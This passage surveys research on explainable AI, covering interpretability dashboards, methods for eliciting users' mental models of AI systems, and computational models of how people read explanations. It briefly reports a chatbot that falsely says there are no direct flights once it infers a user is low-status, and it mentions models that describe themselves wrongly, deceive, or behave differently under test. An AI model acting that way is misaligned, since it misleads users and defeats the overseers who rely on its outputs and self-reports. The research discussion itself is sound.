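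NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), which Broniatowski co-authored, lists the two demands separately. An explanation is "meaningful" if the intended recipient understands it, and it has "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects the reason for an output or the system's process. An explanation can meet either principle without meeting the other. For example, a clear letter that gives an applicant the wrong reasons would be meaningful but inaccurate.

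Phillips and colleagues recognise that the principles can conflict, since adding detail may make an explanation more accurate but less useful to its audience. They therefore allow the level of detail to vary with the audience, as when a neuroscientist describes the same finding differently to a colleague and to a student. Under this approach, a lender may omit details from a letter but may not include anything false.

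The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on use. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers, the organisations that use them, such as a bank that has bought a credit-scoring system, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

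### Giving users access to a model's internals

Several research groups are trying to satisfy both demands with interfaces that let ordinary users see a model's internals. Such interfaces are still unusual. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing interfaces to model internals and found that most serve expert auditors. Some ideas are at an early stage. For example, *Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) proposes letting readers follow a word through a model's layers and annotate how its representation changes.

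In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a working prototype that displays what a chatbot has inferred about its user. They generated thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that each predict one attribute from the model's activations. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time. The dashboard shows each inference beside the chat with a confidence percentage, and the user can correct it.

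The software applies a correction by adding a vector v to the activations x, giving x + Nv, where N sets the strength. Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot about travel to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on an inference about that status.

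The probes that read attributes most accurately were not the best at changing the answers, so the researchers trained a separate set for control. An accurate display of "low status" therefore does not show how much a particular answer depended on that attribute. The accuracy figures also come from imaginary users, and the probes may be less accurate for real ones.

Chen and colleagues report that the nineteen people who tried the dashboard appreciated seeing the inferences, felt more in control, and found that the display helped them expose biased behaviour. Most came from science or technology and nine had doctorates, so other users might respond differently. The researchers also designed the dashboard partly around its users. They chose the four attributes because these influence decisions about people, such as hiring and loans, and then looked for them in the model.

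*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that charts the results of three technical analyses, including the kind of tracing that Lindsey and colleagues used. A second AI model explains each chart in plain language. The software then splits the explanation into claims and checks them against the chart's data. Depending on the chart, 87–100% of the claims passed. This shows that the text mostly matches the analysis, but not that the analysis matches the model. Eidt and Feldhus partly tested whether it does by disabling the features and paths that their tracing had picked out, which changed the output much more than disabling random ones.

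Eighteen computer science students used ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages. Novices averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), and Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations lowered the barrier for beginners.

The result is weak evidence for that. With 18 people, the correlation needed to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The novices also got less than half a question wrong on average, which suggests the questions were too easy to separate the groups. And no group answered the questions without the written explanations, so the explanations may have made no difference.

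Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the language model to act as a teacher. They call a method "agentic interpretability" if the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it, the explanation develops over several turns of conversation, and the model builds and uses a mental model of the user, which helps the user form a better mental model of it. For example, a chess program might work out that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and set puzzles that lead towards a concept the player lacks.

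This is a proposal illustrated with hypothetical examples. It would be hard to evaluate because each person's replies shape the explanation and no two conversations are the same. A more serious problem is that the model's description of itself can be wrong even when nothing suggests that it is trying to deceive, as the account of carrying the 1 shows. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, especially in a deceptive model, and say that direct inspection may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest combining the two by altering a model's internals while it explains itself and looking for contradictions.

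### Where the views conflict

This view conflicts little with the view that users need an accurate mental model of the system, since soundness and faithfulness are much the same requirement. The two views differ over where the facts about the system should come from. A loan officer can study a model's record and learn that it fails for people who are recently self-employed, without anyone inspecting its computation. Inspection becomes necessary when the record is a poor guide, for instance because the model behaves differently under test or because a fault has not yet caused a visible error. Auditors can then inspect the model and tell the officer the few facts that the officer needs.

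Explaining what an output means is also mostly a separate job from working out how the model produced it. Engineers can establish that a missing rental history lowered an applicant's score, and designers can then explain what to do about it. Sometimes the meaning doesn't depend on the mechanism at all. For example, doctors deciding whether a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection justifies antibiotics need to know how often such predictions turn out to be right, which they can check from patients' results.

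The computation also does not determine which explanation to give. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network, like a living body, has no single correct breakdown into parts. A biologist may study organs, cells or molecules, depending on the purpose. Similarly, an engineer and an applicant could receive different accounts of the same loan decision, both faithful. To choose an account for each of them, a designer would have to know what that person wanted to do.

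This view conflicts with the view that explanations should use users' own concepts. Naveed and colleagues hold that an explanation need not be faithful to the model to help people make sense of an output. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. An explanation headed "Why we marked this review as Fake" is about the classifier, and it is false if the classifier used other evidence. Changing the heading to "Reasons to doubt this review" would remove the conflict for shoppers, because the explanation would then be about the review, which they can check for themselves.

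If a shop deleted a customer's review because its classifier relied on a pattern that nobody has named, translating the explanation into shoppers' concepts would not help the customer. The translation would either omit the pattern or call it something else. The shop could instead show the customer examples of what the classifier reacts to, or follow Rudin and use a model that relies only on features the shop can name.

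## Whether users' mental models can be elicited reliably

If a shop deletes a customer's review and wants to help the customer, it has to know what the customer thinks happened. Someone who suspects that a rival complained needs different information from someone who thinks a program reacted to the review's grammar. Researchers call finding this out "elicitation", which means getting a person's mental model into a form that other people can examine.

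Researchers cannot observe mental models directly, so they infer them from what people say, choose, draw or do. A reliable method gives much the same result when another researcher uses it, or when someone repeats it before the user's beliefs have changed. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, a person might give the same account of a system every week but never act on it.

### Asking people to explain

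In an interview, a researcher typically lets someone use a system, asks how they think it works, and follows up on unclear answers. The researcher then transcribes the conversation, labels passages by theme and looks for recurring themes. This assumes that people know what they believe, remember it and can put it into words. An open-ended questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, but the researcher can't follow up on vague answers. Interviewers can, but the results then depend on their skill, as Hoffman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measures for explainable AI*, a guide to evaluating explanations.

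Interviews usually take place after the session. Block and Ragan (2020) warn in *Micro-entries* that by then people may overgeneralise or forget details. A user who changed her mind halfway through may report only what she believed at the end.

Thinking aloud captures people's thoughts closer to when they occur. In the original version, developed by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, people first see an example and then say what they are thinking as they work. The researcher speaks only to remind them to keep talking when they have been silent for a set time, and later transcribes the comments with their timings. The method assumes that people can talk while they work without changing how they think. But they tend to stop talking when a task becomes demanding, so the record may have gaps when they are struggling to understand the system. Some researchers ask questions during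 the task to fill these gaps, but this risks interrupting the thoughts they want to hear.

In a teach-back, the user explains the system to an imaginary learner. This exposes gaps that a short answer can hide, because people often discover that a theory is incomplete only when they try to explain it. But explaining also changes what the user knows, and Hoffman and colleagues cite many studies in which explaining something to oneself improved understanding. That helps in a training course, but in an experiment it means the researcher may record a better mental model than the user had before the teach-back.

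### Scoring answers and predictions

Some researchers ask people to rate statements such as "I know how this tool works" on a five-point scale. The answers are easy to compare, but they measure how well people feel they understand. In the 2012 radio study, familiarity raised that feeling without improving people's test scores. Comprehension questions with right and wrong answers avoid this problem, but they cover only the facts the researchers thought to include.

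A matching task offers several explanations or diagrams and asks which is closest to the person's own idea. Its value depends on the alternatives. Block and Ragan describe a study in which physics students chose which of several problems they would solve most like a given one. The researchers had picked alternatives that let them tell whether a student was relying on superficial details or on the underlying physics. The weakness of a matching task is that someone whose idea is not listed still has to choose something.

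In a prediction test, also called forward simulation, people see an input and say what the system will do with it. In counterfactual simulation, they say what it would do if part of the input changed. The researcher compares their answers with the system's actual outputs. These tests help people who are bad at describing their mental models, because they don't have to, but a correct prediction does not show why the person made it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction. They also want researchers to justify their choice of test cases.

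### Drawings and cards

Drawing suits people who find it easier to show how parts connect than to describe it. The researcher asks for a picture or diagram of the system and compares it with an expert's account. Sanchez and colleagues cite, for example, a study in which people drew the surroundings of voice assistants such as Alexa. A drawing can show causes, sequences and places, but a missing part is hard to interpret. The person may not know about it, may not be able to draw it, or may have thought it too obvious to include. Formal diagrams of boxes and labelled lines are less open to interpretation, but people need practice to make them.

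Researchers can score a diagram or transcript by breaking it into propositions, which are simple statements linking two concepts. Hoffman and colleagues find ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions in an expert's explanation of cruise control. One proposition is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. Researchers can then estimate how complete a user's model is from the share of the expert's propositions that appear in the user's account.

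In card sorting, the researcher writes concepts on cards and the user groups those that belong together. Someone sorting a car's functions might put cruise control with automatic braking because both affect speed, or with the radio because both have buttons on the steering wheel. The groups show which concepts the person finds similar but reveal little about how they understand events or processes, so two drivers could make the same piles and still disagree about when the car will brake.

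### Reading beliefs from behaviour

*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (Villareale and Zhu, 2021) argues that people are often unaware of their mental models, so researchers should also examine what people do. Its preliminary case study used *Hey Robot*, a party game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a particular word without saying it themselves. To get "India", a player might ask where the Taj Mahal is.

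Villareale and Zhu recorded each question and the speaker's reply, and treated the question as evidence of what the player expected to work at that moment. Players began with questions that made sense to them, such as asking how a bird travels to make the speaker say "flying". Some then noticed that the speaker seemed to pick out keywords instead of understanding whole sentences. They started to word their questions like web searches, and one tried to get "Jurassic Park" by asking which film Richard Attenborough was in during the 1990s.

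The change in the questions is evidence that players changed their beliefs without prompting from an interviewer. But it has other possible explanations, such as a player copying a teammate's successful question. Villareale and Zhu also relied partly on analysing what players said between rounds, when some blamed the speaker for a failure and others blamed their own question.

Games are convenient for collecting such traces because mistakes are harmless and players try out their theories. Villareale and Zhu note that people dealing with loans or medical diagnoses have reason to stick to approaches they know are safe. If a loan applicant never experiments with her application, her record is consistent with almost any belief she might hold about the scoring system.

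### Recording beliefs as they change

Most of these methods produce a single description of a mental model that may have changed several times. Block and Ragan propose "micro-entries", short notes that a user writes throughout a session. In each note, the user describes a pattern they notice and how they would explain it. The software records the time and, ideally, the state of the system. The user can revise an earlier note, and the software keeps the old version. It also occasionally prompts the user to reconsider a note.

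Block and Ragan illustrate this with an imaginary user, Shelly, who explores a tool that shows what an image classifier has learned about different categories. One category is the tench, a freshwater fish.

| Minutes | Shelly's note |
|---|---|
| 14 | Asks whether tench are people or fish, because the tool shows fingers and faces |
| 15 | Decides they are fish, because similar categories are fish, but cannot explain the fingers |
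| 18 | Notices that the classifier is accurate on tench despite the confusing features |
| 20 | Suggests that the training photographs show people holding up fish they have caught |

An interview at the end might record only the last idea. The notes also show which observations led to it, so a designer could learn which part of the display was useful.

Micro-entries draw on a method from developmental psychology in which researchers assess children repeatedly while they learn. That method assumes that assessment does not affect the behaviour, but Block and Ragan want the notes to make people reflect and understand more. This effect would be useful in a product, but it means that people who write micro-entries may develop different mental models from people who don't. Having somewhere to store ideas could also help, by freeing memory. Block and Ragan acknowledge that nobody had yet compared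 micro-entries with other methods, and list this as future work.

### Three results from one user

Even without such changes, methods can disagree about the same person. Suppose that an email filter moves a message to the spam folder only if the message contains a link and the user has never written to the sender. When the user reports a message as spam, the filter blocks that sender from then on. It ignores the wording of messages. Nadia has used the filter for a year, and three researchers study her mental model of it. (The filter, Nadia and the results are all invented.)

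An interviewer asks how the filter decides. Nadia says that it looks for words such as "free" and "winner".

Another researcher gives her a prediction test with eight messages, which cover every combination of sender, link and wording:

| Has Nadia written to the sender? | Link? | "Free" or "winner"? | What the filter does | Nadia's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Spam | Spam |
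| No | Yes | No | Spam | Spam |
| No | No | Yes | Inbox | Spam |
| No | No | No | Inbox | Spam |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Inbox | Inbox |
| Yes | Yes | No | Inbox | Inbox |
| Yes | No | Yes | Inbox | Inbox |
| Yes | No | No | Inbox | Inbox |

She gets six out of eight right. If she had applied the theory she gave the interviewer, she would have got only four. Her predictions fit a different rule, that messages from strangers are spam.

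The third researcher asks for a drawing. Nadia draws messages falling through a sieve labelled with a list of words, and an arrow from the "report spam" button to the list. The researcher scores the drawing against four propositions:

- The filter checks for links.
- It checks whether the user has written to the sender.
- A message goes to spam only if it has a link and comes from a new sender.
- Reporting a message changes what the filter does later.

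The drawing contains only the last of the expert's four propositions, so it scores 25%. The interview contains none and scores 0%, while the prediction test scores 75%. The drawing revealed a belief about reporting that the other methods missed. The drawing's score also leaves out Nadia's false belief about words, because the researcher counted only the expert's propositions.

Nadia may have both a theory about words that she picked up somewhere and a habit of distrusting strangers that guides her predictions. Or she may have misunderstood the test. If she was judging whether each message looked like spam to her, her answers came from her own domain model and don't show what she expects of the filter.

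Another test message could help separate these possibilities. Suppose Nadia has signed up for a newsletter from a shop she has never written to, and it contains a link. She wants the newsletter, but the filter will treat it as spam. If she predicts that it will go to the spam folder, she is distinguishing the filter's judgement from her own. If she predicts the inbox, she may be giving her own opinion or may think the filter knows about her subscription, so the researcher has to ask why.

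The choice of messages also affects the score. A test of typical messages might include only plain notes from friends and strangers' advertisements containing links and the word "free". Nadia would get every message right whether she went by words, senders or links. A designer could therefore learn very little from her high score about what she will expect when an unusual message arrives.

### What 88 studies measured

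Researchers who use different methods to elicit mental models may reach different conclusions about similar users. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) systematically reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. For each study, it recorded the definition of a mental model, the elicitation method, and the type of mental model that the method presupposed. It then analysed how these varied with one another and with the type of AI system.

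They found that the studies had two separate goals. Some tested how well people understood a particular system, as a test about Nadia's filter would. Others investigated lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as what people think voice assistants are. The goal affects what counts as a good result, because researchers can check a belief about one filter against the filter itself, but a belief about "AI" in general may be true of some systems and false of others.

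Besides functional and structural models, some studies looked for analogies, such as Nadia's sieve, and some for anthropomorphic ideas, in which people attribute human qualities to a system. A researcher who scores only claims about how the system works would mark "it knows me" as an error or ignore it, although that belief might explain why someone tells a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine.

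Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that the characteristics of the system and the habits of research communities shaped the choice of method more than theoretical commitments did, especially in research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance systems. Matching the method to the system sometimes makes sense, since a driver in traffic can't stop to draw a diagram. Habit is a worse reason, because if one community mostly gives prediction tests and another mostly interviews people, an apparent difference between what drivers and loan officers understand might come from the methods.

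The nine practical guidelines that Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy derive from the review are intended to make researchers choose their methods more deliberately and to make studies easier to compare. The review describes how researchers elicit mental models but does not test which method captures them best. Testing that would require using several methods with the same people.

### An attempt to measure errors in a model

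Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, proposed a method for explainable AI that would identify which parts of a mental model are wrong. They argue that a count of correct predictions is not enough, because it doesn't reveal what caused the mistakes. They distinguish three ways in which a user's model can differ from the system:

| Kind of difference | Example from Nadia's filter |
|---|---|
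| A relevant element is missing | She does not know that links matter |
| An irrelevant element is present | She thinks that the word "free" matters |
| The elements are wrongly related | She thinks that either a link or a new sender is enough |

Collecting the elements that people mention can reveal only missing and irrelevant elements. Asking which elements go together also reveals some wrong relations. Schrills and Franke say that a researcher must also learn the direction of each relation to find all three kinds of error.

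Schrills and Franke's procedure uses an imitation medical AI that classifies patients as having diabetes or not. The researchers write its rules, so they know the right answers and can build in faults like those that result from poor training data. Participants see a set number of patient profiles with the AI's classifications, then reconstruct its rules by choosing from lists. They choose when a rule applies, such as when blood glucose is above a certain level, what else must be true, such as the patient having fatigue, and whether meeting the condition makes a classification of diabetes more or less likely. The researchers would count the correct elements, the missing elements and the correct relations, and could repeat the task after an explanation to see what had changed.

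The paper suggests testing whether people can express their mental models as rules, but leaves this as a next step. Although its abstract describes an evaluation of mental models as a research method, the paper contains only an analysis of existing methods and a proposed procedure, with no participants or results.

The proposal would solve part of Nadia's problem, because it would show whether she had chosen words, links or senders. But the lists may prompt people to choose factors they had never considered. The proposed scores also do not count irrelevant elements, one of the three kinds of error. A participant who selected every factor on the list would have no missing elements and would not be penalized for the irrelevant ones. People who think in examples ("this patient is like the last one") would have to invent rules to complete the task.

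### Questions that create the model they ask about

The lists are one example of a wider problem. Norman observed that people asked for a reason may feel obliged to give one even if they had none before. Block and Ragan add that participants may try to describe the mental model they think the researcher expects. Nadia might never have thought about how her filter works until the interviewer asked, in which case her theory about words was a guess on the spot.

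Descriptions of a system can have a similar influence. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment with 48 people who used an AI writing assistant. The researchers gave each half of the group a different description of the system to shape their mental models. They recruited people who said they understood such tools poorly, because experienced users often already have a mental model. A questionnaire that mentions training data or confidence scores could unintentionally teach newcomers in the same way.

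Researchers can reduce the influence of their questions by asking the most open ones first and leaving lists and diagrams until later, so that these don't affect the first answers. It also helps to accept "I don't know". Comparing people who had the interview with people who only used the system would show whether the questions affected later behaviour. These precautions don't remove the influence entirely, but they make it possible to estimate.

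### People who can predict but not describe

Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or wrong. An interview would underestimate what such people can do. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions.

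How serious this is depends on what the designer needs. If a loan officer only has to know when to overrule a score, good predictions may be enough, even if the officer can't explain them. If the officer has to justify the decision to an applicant, being unable to explain them is itself a problem. Good predictions could also fail without warning when the system changes, because an officer who can't say what they depend on won't know which changes matter.

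### Small samples and misleading averages

Interviews and drawings take so long to analyse that studies often use few people. Hoffman and colleagues think 10 to 12 are enough, provided they are representative. That is a reasonable number for finding common beliefs. But if one user in ten holds a dangerous belief about a system, a random sample of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9¹²). The chance is 35% with 10 people, the number Naveed and colleagues interviewed for MIND-X.

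Interviewing more people helps only if they differ in ways that affect their mental models. Most of the MIND-X interviewees had a computing background. Interviewing another hundred people like them would give a precise picture of how computing graduates think, but it might still miss what other shoppers think.

Larger studies usually report averages, which can conceal different mental models. Suppose 100 people take Nadia's prediction test. If all of them assume that messages from strangers are spam, the average score is 75%. If 50 know the filter's rule exactly and 50 go by words alone, half score 100% and half score 50%, so the average is also 75%. One sentence about links would help everybody in the first case, but in the second, half the users need no help and the other half need to learn about both links and senders. Researchers can tell these cases apart by checking which questions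 each person got wrong and grouping people with similar patterns before averaging. Sanchez and colleagues cite a study in which Kunkel and colleagues (2021) set out to identify such group-specific mental models of recommender systems.

### Combining methods

The usual response to these problems is to use more than one method. Hoffman and colleagues recommend this, and say there is enough evidence to conclude that different methods can agree. A designer has much better reason to act on a belief when an interview, a drawing and a prediction test all suggest it than when only one does. The methods need different weaknesses, though. An interview and a teach-back both rely on what people can put into words, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

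Disagreement can also be useful. The differences between Nadia's 0%, 25% and 75% would lead a researcher to ask why she predicted spam for messages without suspicious words. Averaging the three into a single score would hide those differences.

Checking stated beliefs against behaviour is stronger still, if the researcher predicts beforehand what each belief would lead a person to do. Someone who thinks the filter reacts to words might remove "free" from a message to a friend who has the same filter. Someone who thinks it reacts to strangers might check her spam folder after giving a new client her address. If Nadia did both, that would suggest she uses each idea in different situations.

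Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that if the quality of people's mental models matches their performance in an initial study, later studies could save effort by measuring performance alone. Researchers would need to check the match again if the system, the users or the task changed significantly, because people can perform well for reasons that no longer apply.

These methods are better at answering narrow questions than at recovering everything a person believes. A few well-chosen messages and a follow-up interview could settle whether users know that the filter checks for links. A complete description of Nadia's mental model would be much less certain, but a designer deciding whether to add a sentence about links would not need one.

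### When the system acts over many steps

A spam filter makes one decision about each message, whereas an AI agent may take many steps, each affecting what it does next. Expecting a user to predict the whole sequence is unreasonable. Someone who could predict each of 20 steps with 95% accuracy, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Hoffman and colleagues describe a more practical approach from research on game-playing programs. Participants watched a replay of two software agents competing in a strategy game. After every few decisions, the researchers paused the replay and asked what one of the agents would do next. Later they asked what it had done and why the participants had made their predictions. The same procedure could work with a recording of a coding agent. It would show where a user's expectations began to go wrong, which a single question at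 the end could not.

An agent based on a language model may also act differently when it gets the same request twice, so a user's failed prediction could reflect this variation instead of a misunderstanding. Researchers could run the agent many times and ask users to predict how often it will do something, or they could ask about facts that stay the same from run to run, such as which files a coding agent can open.

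People who use agents leave richer traces of their behaviour, since researchers can see which permissions they grant, what they specify in advance and which results they check. But these traces are harder to interpret. A programmer who lets an agent work unsupervised may understand its limits, trust it too much or be in a hurry. The agent may also do most of its work while the user is elsewhere, and thinking aloud would record nothing about the steps the user never saw.

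Sanchez and colleagues plan to have researchers at their 2027 workshop elicit each other's mental models of either a coding agent or an image generator. The researchers will work in pairs and choose from several methods. The workshop's open questions include whether results from different methods can be meaningfully compared, and how to track a mental model that changes as a person uses the system.

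## Whether a formal model of the user can predict what an explanation conveys

Interviews, drawings and prediction tests show how people understand one system, and researchers have to repeat them whenever a designer changes the display. Researchers can instead build a formal model, as equations or a program, of how people interpret explanations, and test whether it predicts what they conclude. If it does, a designer could try a new display on the model before showing it to anyone. Mueller (2020), in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a model in which users adjust their understanding intuitively from feedback and also revise it by deliberately testing hypotheses. Other researchers have since compared such models with people's answers in experiments.

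### Comparing the AI's reasons with one's own

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) studied saliency maps, which mark the areas of an image that most influenced a classifier. According to their theory, without an explanation, people expect the AI to classify an image as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their prediction towards the answer whose map it most resembles.

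The theory expresses this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the image, c is a possible answer such as "dog", and e is the saliency map. P(c | x) is the probability a person assigns, before seeing the map, to the AI answering c. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), measures how readily the person would have given that map as the reason for c. The sum runs over all possible answers c′ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result, P(c | e, x), is the person's belief after seeing the map.

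The likelihood depends on similarity:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)]

The similarity s compares the AI's map with the one people would draw for c. It is 0 if the two maps have nothing in common and 1 if they have the same pattern. To calculate s, one multiplies the two maps' values at each point, adds up the products, and divides by the length of each map (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar, and is the only one Yang and colleagues had to fit to people's answers.

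Suppose that a photograph shows a dog holding a tennis ball, and the AI must answer "dog" or "tennis ball". Without a map, 70% of people expect "dog". Dividing the picture into three areas instead of thousands of pixels keeps the arithmetic short (the numbers are invented):

| | Dog's face | Ball | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's saliency map | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Map people would draw for "dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
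| Map people would draw for "tennis ball" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The AI's map has a length of √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25, and the other two have a length of 1. Its similarity is therefore 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 to the "dog" map and 1/1.25 = 0.8 to the "tennis ball" map. If λ is 5, the likelihoods are 5e⁻² = 0.68 for "dog" and 5e⁻¹ = 1.84 for "tennis ball". The probability that a person now gives to "tennis ball" is

(1.84 × 0.3) / (1.84 × 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.7) = 0.54

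so the map has raised it from 30% to 54%.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the AI answered. If the AI answered "tennis ball", the map helped. But the AI might have answered "dog" because it had learned that things with a ball in front of them are usually dogs. The map would then be faithful but still lead people to the wrong prediction.

### The test on 89 images

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 30 that a neural network had classified correctly and 59 that it had misclassified. Participants chose which of two labels they thought the AI had given each photograph. One label was always correct. The other was the AI's wrong answer or, if the AI had been right, a label it easily confused with the correct one. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and their answers supplied the starting beliefs, P(c | x). Another 46 also saw saliency maps. In a separate study,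 65 people marked the areas that mattered for the correct label and 72 marked those that mattered for the other. These markings served as the maps people would draw.

People who saw no map expected the AI to be right 73% of the time. The researchers' statistical analysis gives these averages for how often people predicted the AI's answer:

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was wrong | 33% | 47% |
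| The AI was right | 86% | 83% |

The maps helped people notice mistakes, although they still missed more than half. On 33 of the 89 images, people did worse with the map than without it.

The theory reproduced this pattern without any information about which answers were mistakes. Across the images, its predicted accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy, in an analysis that Yang and colleagues had not planned. Much of that agreement may come from the starting beliefs, since people were already far more accurate when the AI was right. Comparing the full theory with the starting beliefs alone is a better test. Adding the maps reduced the average squared error only slightly, by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024) on answers that run from 0 to 1. Versions of the theory with a less psychologically plausible measure of similarity, or with a likelihood that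 did not rise steadily with similarity, also fitted worse.

The 73% figure is weaker support for the idea that people project their own views onto the AI. Most people find these photographs easy, so they would give the same answers if they assumed that the AI was accurate. A test with photographs that people often get wrong would distinguish the two explanations.

The theory does not yet save much effort. Yang and colleagues needed data from 178 people to predict the answers of 46. But a designer could reuse the drawings to compare many kinds of saliency map on the same photographs without asking anyone to draw again. The researchers suggest that software might one day generate the drawings.

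### A simulated user who learns and forgets

Many explanations contain numbers or rules that users have to learn, and Yang and colleagues' theory does not cover learning. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built CoXAM, a model that does. It simulates a person learning how an AI works from one of two displays. The "weights" display gives each attribute a fixed factor. Users multiply each attribute's value by its factor and add the results, and the sign of the total indicates the answer. The "rules" display is a flow chart of cut-offs, such as whether a wine has more than 11% alcohol. Unlike a SHAP chart, which explains one output, each display describes a simple imitation of the AI that stays the same for every case.

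Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while using the displays. To predict the AI's answer from weights, some students did rough sums, while others went by a general impression of which attributes pushed which way. With rules, they followed the flow chart from the top. When they had to change the answer by altering one attribute, some worked the sum backwards or relied on their impressions. Others moved a value across one of the chart's cut-offs or repeated an earlier change. CoXAM includes all seven strategies.

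Its memory comes from ACT-R, an established psychological theory of how people think and remember. CoXAM stores every factor and cut-off as a separate item with an activation

A = ln(Σ tⱼ^−0.5) − m + ε

where tⱼ is the time since the user's jth use of the item, m counts the ways in which the item fails to match what the user is trying to recall, and ε is random noise. The simulated user recalls the item only if A is above a threshold. Leaving out m and ε and measuring time in seconds, a cut-off that the user read 10 and 40 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.316 + 0.158) = −0.75. One that the user read only once, 40 seconds ago, has −1.84. If the threshold is −1, the user remembers the first cut-off and has forgotten the other.

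Following a flow chart from memory takes several such recalls in a row, because the user needs the attribute, the cut-off and the next branch at every step. If each recall succeeded 90% of the time, the user would correctly follow a path that needed six of them only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

Another part of CoXAM turns evidence into an answer and a response time. With weights, the strength of the evidence is the absolute value of the contributions' sum divided by the sum of their absolute values. Contributions of +5 and +4 give 1, the strongest possible evidence, while +5 and −4 give 1/9. Weaker evidence makes the simulated user slower and the answer closer to a guess.

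Finally, CoXAM has to choose a strategy. It gives each one a value

V = U − γT

where U is the probability of a correct answer, T is the expected time in seconds, and γ is how much accuracy the user would give up to save a second. A small neural network learns by trial and error, on other datasets, to pick strategies with a high value. A hurried user, who has a large γ, will accept a less accurate strategy if it is quick.

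### Rules and weights with 340 people

Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 340 people online. Each person had 40 forward simulation trials, in which they predicted the AI's answer, and 40 counterfactual trials, in which they changed an attribute to reverse it. The paper reports 27,600 trials in total, though 80 each would make 27,200. The AI used six attributes to classify either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The explanations were weights, rules or a random mixture of the two, and participants saw them in only some of the trials. The explanations agreed with the AI in 90% of cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would score 90%. Someone who guessed would score 50%.

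| Forward simulation | Explanation on screen | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, rules | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Wine, rules | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Wine, weights | No significant difference | 72.3% |

People used rules well while they could see them but had trouble remembering them. Taking the weights away made no significant difference, and Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people absorb weights more easily. That may be right for wine, but people in the weights group may have paid little attention to the factors and learned mainly from the AI's correct answers, which participants saw after every forward trial. No group went without explanations altogether, so the study has no baseline for how much people learned from the answers alone.

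Reversing the AI's answer was harder. For wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the displays.

Rawshan and colleagues adjusted CoXAM's settings, such as the memory threshold and γ, separately for each participant. They then compared simulated and real average accuracy in 12 combinations of dataset, display and testing condition. The correlation was 0.91 for forward simulation, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, and 0.72 for counterfactual simulation, with a typical error of 5.5 points. CoXAM can therefore reproduce the main pattern, but this is less demanding than predicting it, because the settings came from the same people's answers. A much simpler model assumed only that people follow the flow chart and sometimes slip at random. For the people who saw rules about mushrooms,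 it did slightly better than CoXAM on a measure that penalises extra settings.

### Choosing between two displays

Suppose that a bank wants to teach its loan officers how its scoring model works, and a designer has drafted a list of weights and a flow chart. The designer could give CoXAM both drafts, a set of past applications and the model's answers to them. CoXAM would then simulate a few hundred officers, with settings drawn from those of earlier participants. Its results for wine and mushrooms show what the designer would get back. For weights, the table gives the more accurate of the two strategies:

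| Simulated users | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, on screen | 72.1% in 8.7 s | 75.5% in 11.2 s |
| Wine, from memory | 65.5% in 8.3 s | 73.5% in 11.0 s |
| Mushrooms, on screen | 74.6% in 9.2 s | 64.6% in 11.0 s |
| Mushrooms, from memory | 63.2% in 8.9 s | 60.9% in 10.7 s |

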